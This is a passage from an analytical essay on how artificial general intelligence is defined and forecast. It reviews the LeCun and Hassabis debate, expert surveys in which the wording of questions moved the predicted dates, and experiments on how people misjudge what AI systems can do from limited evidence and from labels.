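*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026), which LeCun wrote with three coauthors, presents the fullest version of his side of the argument. It proposes replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't. The proposed measure of SAI is how quickly a system learns new skills.

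They restate the chess argument using Magnus Carlsen as the example, whom many regard as the best human player in history. They argue that he is not objectively good at chess, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better, and that he only seems good because other people are worse. They say people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

The last claim is hard to reconcile with how far human learning extends beyond what evolution selected for. People can prove theorems about prime numbers and land aircraft in fog, though their ancestors didn't need either skill to survive. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation as something animals do and people can't do at a high level. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, but far less precisely than a bat, so human learning also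 has limits.

The invention of chess, which Hassabis cites in his reply, is good evidence of that wide reach. It can't show how much lies beyond it, because people invent games that people can play. If other games would fascinate a mind with a hundred times the memory, we wouldn't notice that they were missing.

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that all the popular definitions of AGI fail. They call Hassabis's inconsistent, for example, because a definition limited to people and to cognitive tasks isn't general. That objection holds only if "general" means "without limits", which it rarely does in ordinary English. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that taking people as the model could lead researchers to aim too low. That second concern is reasonable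 whether or not one accepts the definition.

They reject Legg and Hutter's measure as infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. But a system does not need to be strong in all of them to score well. The weights add up to a finite number, so some finite set of environments carries nearly all of the weight. Better reasons to reject the measure as a practical goal are that its scores depend on the choice of reference machine and cannot be calculated.

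SAI has similar problems. It covers only tasks that have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave for others to define. They say that testing skills one by one would be endless, but somebody still has to choose what a system should learn before measuring how fast it learns. Chollet's definition, which they acknowledge is the closest to theirs, also depends on a choice of tasks. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as the definitions they criticise. If a company built a system that could quickly learn to outperform people at everything people do, most people would call it an AGI.

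### Whether specialists will win

The paper also makes an engineering claim that changing the terminology would not settle. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and say in summary that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. They cite AlphaFold and studies in which training a network on several tasks at once made it worse at some of them.

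Their main theoretical argument is that a system with finite energy must divide it among its tasks, so the share for each approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They present this as a restatement of the no free lunch theorem, but it is a different argument. It assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, whereas learning algebra, for example, also helps a student learn physics.

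*No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, an online discussion, adds that although the resources of a general system may well be enough to produce a slightly better specialist for any one problem, the argument doesn't show how much better. An engineer with a larger budget could also put all the specialists into one system.

Goldfeder and colleagues partly allow for this, accepting that one system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts, as some language models do when they send different pieces of text to different parts of the network. This makes their prediction hard to test. If a single system predicted protein structures and folded laundry better than any specialist, they could attribute its success to specialised parts, while Hassabis could call the system general.

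The evidence so far is mixed. AlphaFold supports the case for specialized systems, while OpenAI's mathematical results, which all came from one model, support the case for general ones, at least within mathematics.

LeCun's sharper disagreement with the industry is about language models. He has long argued that their errors build up as they write. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake with each word, the chance that n words are all correct is

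(1 − e)^n.

If a model makes an average of one mistake per hundred words, a 100-word passage has a 37 per cent chance of being free of mistakes, and a 1,000-word passage has about a 0.004 per cent chance. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model never notices or repairs a mistake. Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves. Language models have also produced long computer-checked proofs, which would hardly ever happen if mistakes accumulated this way at anything like that rate.

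LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, which learns to predict what will follow from an action. He wants it to predict an abstract description instead of every detail. In a film of a tree on a windy day, a system cannot predict how each leaf will move, but it can predict that the tree will stay where it is. The world model would learn by *self-supervision*, in which a system hides part of its data and tries to predict the hidden part from the rest. Language models also learn this way, from text.

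Here the two camps agree more than their quarrel suggests. DeepMind's MuZero planned with a world model in 2019, and two of the newer examples that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, Genie 2 and Dreamer 4, also came from Google DeepMind. Hassabis doesn't think today's models are enough either. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz quotes him as saying that the problem of getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. His research disagreement with LeCun is over how much of the eventual system will come from models like today's, and it has little to do with the word "general".

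### Whether either view implies a date

LeCun called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". His reason was that language models can't cope with the complexity of the physical world, not that human intelligence is specialised. If anything, specialisation is a reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because a limited set of abilities should be easier to match than an unlimited one.

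Hassabis's theory gives no date either. Computers were already universal machines in the 1950s, and the brain is much older. Between his reply to LeCun and October 2026, he brought his forecast forward by several years, although the mathematics had not changed.

The choice of definition affects the date given for AGI's arrival. In the same month as the quarrel, Legg said that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many of the cognitive tasks that people do, could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder. Others think AGI is already here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an argument that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have provided. The Decoder also reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, told an interviewer he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had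 seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

A forecast about a particular ability would be easier to check. LeCun thinks reaching dog-level intelligence is harder than getting from there to human intelligence. If a robot controlled mainly by a language model learned to tidy unfamiliar kitchens after an afternoon's practice, he would be wrong about language models, even if he still refused to call the robot general. Hassabis's October forecast would be wrong if, in 2030, such models still could not learn a job over several months, however broad their other skills.

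## Expert surveys in which the wording moved the date

LeCun and Hassabis each spoke for himself, as Simon had in 1957. A survey puts the same question to hundreds of researchers, so one bold forecaster matters less. Its organizers can also vary the question and see how the answers change. In the largest series of AI surveys, changing the wording moved the predicted date of human-level AI by more than half a century.

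Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh group built the robot Freddy, ran one of the first such surveys in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for a computer to reach the intelligence of an adult human. Very few chose five or ten years, and the rest split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Few would therefore have agreed with the forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970.

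In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third of the predictors said it was 15 to 25 years away. Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people repeated this as evidence that experts know nothing special about the question. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys described below, pointed out the error in 2016, and they agreed.

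In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked specialists and non-experts the same question and found that the specialists typically expected human-level machines decades later. The median answer was 2061 among AI specialists and 2065 among robotics specialists.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Replies came from 352 people (21 per cent). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which covered six conferences and journals and got 2,778 replies.

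Most respondents estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The others estimated the date of *full automation of labour* (FAOL), when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" better than people and at lower cost. In 2023 both groups were told to disregard any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a law against robot surgeons would not delay either milestone.

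In 2023 the researchers assigned the questions at random and used 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. With groups that large, differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain a large difference in their answers.

The table gives the year by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50 per cent chance of being reached. The figures for December 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

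| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The later paper gives 2136 instead of 2138 for FAOL in 2016, probably because the original abstract rounded 122 years to 120.

The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL are in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any occupation, so every occupation can be automated. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it could come earlier, because some tasks aren't part of any occupation. Yet in 2023 the forecast for FAOL was 69 years later than the forecast for HLMI. Even the 10 per cent dates were in the wrong order, with HLMI in 2027 and FAOL in 2037.

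A head teacher has to decide which of a dozen problems to deal with first, but that decision is also a task, so it doesn't show that a job is more than its tasks. The head teacher also has to answer for the result, which matters here only if it makes a machine unable to do the work. People's unwillingness to let a machine do it doesn't count, because the instruction about adoption excludes it.

The choice of question also affected the forecasts more than where the respondents came from. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74, a difference of 44 years. The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL differed by 77 years.

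### Possible reasons for the gap

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to other differences between the questions that might have contributed.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or an economic collapse might have allowed for it in their FAOL dates. This can't explain much of the gap, though. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI forecast rises from 10 per cent in 2027 to 50 per cent in 2047, so it should be around 30 per cent in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is 10 per cent. For disruption alone to account for the difference, respondents would have to think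 there was about a two-in-three chance of a disaster that prevented the milestone from being reached by 2037.

The FAOL group also had to answer other questions first. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. By the time they reached the FAOL question, they had a hard case in mind, while people in the HLMI group could answer about "every task" with an ordinary task in mind.

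This is more plausible, but an odd result from 2016 suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Respondents from Asia who were asked when a single occupation, AI researcher, would be automated said in 109 years, while others from Asia put HLMI 30 years away. For North Americans, the figures were 124 and 74 years. A machine that could do every task could do AI research, so the date for AI researcher should not be the later one. If the questions came in the same order as in 2023, the respondents who gave that date had not yet reached the question about the last occupation.

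The remaining suggestion is that researchers don't think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. "Task" may bring to mind something short with a clear result, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" may suggest a whole working life, with colleagues, emergencies and loosely defined duties. This would fit the results for AI researchers. It would also mean that many respondents took "every task" less literally than intended, so the HLMI date would be a forecast of something easier than HLMI.

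The median estimates in 2016 were 100 years until full automation of labour (FAOL) was 50 per cent likely and about 41 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so a few extreme answers did not create the gap.

The 2023 survey also produced a third estimate without asking for a date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, the remaining two thirds would take another twenty at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date, but weakly, because each respondent judged only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

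An experiment that changed one thing at a time could separate these explanations. For example, half of the HLMI group could be asked to name the hardest task they can think of before giving a date. If their dates moved towards those of the FAOL group, the order of the questions would explain at least part of the gap.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Another experiment in the surveys varied the format of the question. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. The other half estimated how likely it was within certain numbers of years, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40. A researcher who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the 50 per cent question in the first format and "50 per cent" to the 20-year question in the second.

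People asked to name years put the 50 per cent point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. In 2016 the effect was smaller but in the same direction. The regression in that paper, which allows for region, seniority, gender and citations, implies that asking for years shortened a person's forecast by about 29 per cent.

One possible reason is that people are more hesitant to give a high probability to something that has never happened than to name a year. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which format produces more accurate forecasts, so they combined the two.

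To do this, they drew a smooth curve through each person's three answers, showing the probability rising over time. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 45 and 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, although none of them gave that answer. The published date therefore does not mean that half of researchers expect HLMI by then, and it can hide a great deal of disagreement.

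A headline about the 2023 survey could thus give the date as 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that all four came from the same researchers in the same month.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts by people who aren't AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Those who saw the odds of other rare events gave far lower estimates, and changing how the question was asked changed the results by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may affect them less, but it still doubled their estimate of the time until HLMI.

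### The latest survey and the date people hear about

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. Its researchers removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. They published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, they still could not say why the gap between HLMI and FAOL was so large.

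Since 2016, the forecast date for HLMI had moved 19 years earlier and the one for FAOL 40 years earlier. But the respondents answered before almost all of the progress on the ARC tests, and before OpenAI's mathematical results. AI Impacts also thinks the survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences through which it found researchers. The survey's results therefore better reflect what academic researchers believed at the end of 2024 than what the field believes now.

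News reports usually give only the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski found evidence that reports had used the HLMI figures far more widely than those for FAOL. He argued that presenting them separately, without a single main result, "left room for selective interpretations", so he combined them into one estimate. This solves the problem of selective reporting, but the average of two contradictory answers may be no closer to the truth than either.

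The surveys also cover particular abilities, and those forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 2016 researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do a reasonable job of that soon after its release in late 2022. In 2023 they expected AI to take about twenty years longer to prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem than to write a bestselling novel. If even a modest share of OpenAI's mathematical results hold up, AI did not need the extra twenty years for mathematics.

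The 2022 and 2023 surveys were fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. From one to the other, the predicted dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. Dates that were already close had less room to move, which explains some of the difference. But the contrast also suggests that researchers' ideas about human-level AI changed more than their expectations of what machines would soon be able to do.

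ChatGPT, the publicity around it and the companies' claims were all part of those fourteen months, so the surveys cannot separate their effects. The random assignment is strong evidence that a question's definition and format affect forecasts. But none of the surveys tested whether talk of general problem solving does too. That would have required showing some respondents a phrase like "solve intelligence" or "general problem solver" and comparing their forecasts with everyone else's.

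### Looser and stricter definitions

HLMI is a demanding standard, because a single task that machines can't do is enough to delay it. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a looser one in 2012 and 2013, under which a machine had to do most human jobs as well as a typical person does. Their respondents' median date was 2040, about twenty years earlier than the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey. The looser definition may explain only part of that gap. As Walsh pointed out, 72 of their 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and people who choose to work on AGI may be more likely than others to expect it soon.

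A survey from late 2019 suggests that researchers can be insensitive to such differences. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked when machines would be able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The last tenth of tasks may well be the hardest, so this milestone should come earlier than HLMI. Yet the combined forecast was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 forecast for HLMI in 2016. By contrast, replacing "task" with "occupation" added decades, though it should have made little difference.

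Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, avoids some of this vagueness by listing tests. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires one system that can do all of the following:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a yearly competition for chatbots;
- get 90 per cent on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test;
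- learn Montezuma's Revenge, the game that defeated DQN, in less than 100 hours of play.

Its question about the "first general AI system" requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, score highly on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

Metaculus's question list on 26 July 2026 showed median forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. The four-year gap makes sense here because the stronger system has to do more. But exact criteria can measure the wrong thing. GPT-4 met the SAT requirement in 2023, but the Loebner Prize is no longer held, so the weaker milestone may depend less on what AI can do than on whether anyone runs a suitable conversation test and trains the same system on an old video game.

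Grace and colleagues record that the forecast date for the stronger system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in early 2025. By July 2026 it had moved slightly later, even though language models had improved a great deal. This may be partly because a model that writes better proofs is not much closer to building a toy Ferrari.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, as well as *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

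Forecasters gave those dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The middle estimate of the chance of this was 80 per cent. An expert with exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. She would think AGI 50 per cent likely only by some later year, so the headline "experts expect AGI in 2050" makes her sound more confident than she is.

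The question is also about what a panel will agree on. If many of its members come to share LeCun's view that the term AGI makes no sense, they may decline to say that AGI exists, whatever the systems can do. A similar wording had already forced the Forecasting Research Institute to revise its first report, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. Forecasters had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of events, and the report had treated their answers as the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who was certain that a scenario would win by 51 votes to 49 would answer 51 per cent, even though she gave it a 100 per cent chance of winning.

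The middle forecast can also hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived when it is defined more loosely. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22 per cent said such a system already existed, and another 24 per cent expected one within two years. The sample was small, and these researchers answered nearly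 two years later than those in the last AI Impacts survey, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the definition.

### Dating an automated coder

Some forecasters now prefer to forecast a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, an American group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an *automated coder* will arrive, a system that could replace all the human programmers at a company trying to build AGI.

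Programming is easier to measure than intelligence in general. The research group METR measures the length of a programming task by the time a skilled person would need, then estimates how long tasks can get before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. Forecasters can follow this estimate from month to month, but nobody can observe small steps towards high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

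The other reason is that an automated coder might speed up the research that leads to everything else, a modest version of Good's argument about machines that design machines. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that participants mostly expected AI to help with programming first, then carry out parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. If they are right, the arrival of an automated coder would be an early warning of the later stages.

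How much warning an automated coder would give of AGI depends on what else slows research down. One participant expected tools to make their programming five times as fast. If programming takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's time, research as a whole would become only about one and a half times as fast, and even instant programming would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. The rest of the time goes on choosing questions, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. A forecaster who estimates the date of AGI from the date of an automated coder has to make an assumption about how quickly AI will take over those activities too.

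The forecasts remain unsettled. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Even forecasts about programming may depend on the form of the question. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80 per cent success on METR's test. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. At that pace, the record would reach eight hours in about September 2027. But when the institute asked for the year in which a model would reach eight hours, the median expert answer was 2030. The superforecasters, who had predicted almost the same figure as the experts for the end of 2026, gave a median answer of 2028. The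 experts may have expected progress to slow down sharply in 2027, or, like the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, they may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

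## How people judge what an AI system can do from what they have seen it do

When people see an AI system do one thing, they guess what else it can do. Such guesses are usually good when they are about other people. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, because she had to learn fractions first. People who are good at one thing also tend to be good at others, as Spearman found with schoolchildren.

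A language model does not learn subjects in the order a school teaches them, and it may answer one question correctly and then get a very similar one wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this pattern as a problem of hidden strengths and weaknesses. A user who judges a model as she would judge a colleague may therefore trust it with the wrong tasks.

### Nineteen thousand guesses about one answer from another

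*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people judge what a language model can do from an answer they have seen it give. Online respondents read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers did not name the model, so respondents could not rely on its reputation. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey collected 18,972 judgements.

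In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's mind, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that probably would and used more of those. The data therefore show what kinds of answer people generalise from, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

People's guesses followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person would revise an estimate. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81 per cent of the time. A formula based only on whether the AI system had answered the other question correctly was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

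People were more likely to revise their view of a model's abilities after it made a mistake than after it succeeded. The average chance of a revision, as predicted by BERT, was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. If a model got an easy question about colours right, people were unlikely to think better of its chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds. Descartes judged animals in much the same way, by what they failed to do.

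### How a better model can serve its users worse

Vafa and his coauthors illustrate the danger with two imaginary models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus but, unlike any human student, fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler.

Suppose a user has a hundred questions of each of three types. She sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets a hundred right answers. She sees the second model solve a problem in multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it all three hundred questions. It gets two hundred right and a hundred wrong. If a wrong answer does her more harm than a right answer does her good, she was better off with the first model, even though it is weaker.

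To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them. For each pair of questions they used BERT to estimate b, the probability people would give to a correct answer, and checked whether the model did answer correctly (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The score for each question was

y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

which they then scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much it matters to distrust a wrong answer. With α = 1, the score suits a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, it suits one who has to be 99 per cent sure. Three of the eight models scored as follows:

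| Model | User needs 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when errors carried a small penalty and worst when the penalty was largest. The proposed explanation is that larger models give people false confidence. A capable model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's expectations, so they fail to foresee its remaining mistakes.

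The reversal is small. At 99 per cent, GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs. The scaling also removes most of the credit GPT-4 would get for making fewer mistakes, so the result does not mean that its users would see more errors in total. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. Every model in the comparison scored near 0.38, which means that people would give it roughly a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering questions it was about to fail. The evidence that people can't tell where a model will fail is therefore stronger than the evidence that better models make this worse.

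Some of Llama-2's failures are surprising. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a sum wrong. It identified Claire's position after several swaps in a football team, but not Alice's in an almost identical question. It gave the right answer about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

All eight models are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are easier to predict, which users also need to know.

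### One ability or many

People also expect an AI's abilities to be more closely connected than they are. In the experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) calls this a "general intelligence bias". People with this bias in effect give each system a single number, as Epoch's index does, and use it to predict how well the system will do at everything.

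According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who form an impression of an AI system on one kind of task carry it over to others, and services such as ChatGPT may reinforce this habit by presenting many capabilities as one agent. Even if several specialised programs were producing the answers, users would have little reason to suspect it.

People seem to fill the gaps in their knowledge of a machine with what they know about themselves. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about AGI, argues that AI experts do this too. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in a series of decisions. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

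Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that participants treated an AI's failure at something people find easy, or its success at something people find hard, as strong evidence about its overall performance. This can lead people to reject a useful system because of one silly mistake, or to adopt a poor one because of one impressive result.

A later experiment suggests that such judgements may matter less once people have to act on them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, all on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and a correct diagram earned them 50 cents.

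Bids fell as failures increased, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general opinion of how useful AI was to them.

The bids also show how little people learned from the failures. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had just seen, and did not mind risk, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. The actual bids varied by 6 cents instead of 20. Most bids were low, possibly because participants disliked risk or because some doubted they could write good instructions for the tool, which they had to do themselves. Neither reason easily explains why they valued a tool that failed half the time almost as much as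 one that failed once in ten.

### What a name changes

People often hear what a system is called before they see it do anything. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested whether the name matters. They asked each of 397 people, most of them in Britain, about one of ten terms, without describing what the system did. The terms included "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model".

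The term used for a system affected people's general impressions of it, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18 per cent of the variation in how competent it seemed. People rated a system called "artificial intelligence" as more competent than one called "machine learning", "algorithm" or "decision support system", although all four terms could describe the same system. But "computer" and "computer program" also got high ratings for competence, so sounding advanced was not the only thing that helped.

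The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference to these judgments. On a five-point scale, ratings for every other term were within 0.14 points of those for "artificial intelligence", while ratings for identifying faces and diagnosing mental illness were 1.7 points apart. With about forty people per term, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but not one as large as the effect of the task.

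Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a human may have led people to think of every term simply as "not a human". A name may also matter most when people have little else to go on. The competence questions included, for example, whether the system had great potential in what it could be used for. Someone with no particular use in mind can answer that only from the name, but most people already have an opinion about whether a machine can diagnose depression. The AI Impacts surveys showed a similar contrast between human-level AI and specific tasks after ChatGPT's release.

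In another experiment, with 622 people, the system either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated staff in a call centre. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence". But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning work, so a result about one term and one task may not apply to another.

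### Help that was not there

A name could also change how well people work with a system. To test this, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people an AI that did nothing. They borrowed the method from drug trials, in which some patients take a pill with no active ingredient, because expecting to get better can itself make people feel better.

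In one experiment, participants unscrambled letters to make words. The researchers told some of them that an AI would watch their face and heart rate through a webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them, and told others that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes. A third group expected no help. But everyone got the same puzzles in random order. In the 255 usable results, people told that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes had higher expectations of their own performance than the other groups did (a correlation of 0.24). The more elaborate story about the webcam had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. The three groups solved about the same share of the puzzles, between 68 and 71 per cent.

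In a follow-up, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 with its help and 21.1 on their own, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They solved about 24.5 with it, almost exactly as they had predicted, but they also solved about 24.3 without it, so they had underestimated what they could do alone. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the AI more highly.

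In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse the effect by telling some participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. The task was to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen. Participants expected to do better with the AI whether they had read this description or a positive one. They did do slightly better when they believed it was on, answering 90.1 per cent correctly instead of 89.4 and responding about 7 milliseconds faster.

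People may have been optimistic because they had not read the warning properly. In an online follow-up, the researchers gave the negative description to 90 people and made half of them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The other half expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer the questions expected almost no such advantage, but they still expected to work faster and perform better overall with the AI, even though they had just confirmed that it had made other people perform worse.

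*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports that people expected to do better with a standard computer mouse when the researchers labelled it "AI-assisted". The label did not change their results or the ratings they gave after the task.

All these experiments were about whether AI would help with one simple task, so they provide little evidence of how wide a range of tasks people expect it to handle. But they suggest that correcting a product's description may not be enough to correct people's expectations, because many already expect AI to help.

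### What the public expects, and when

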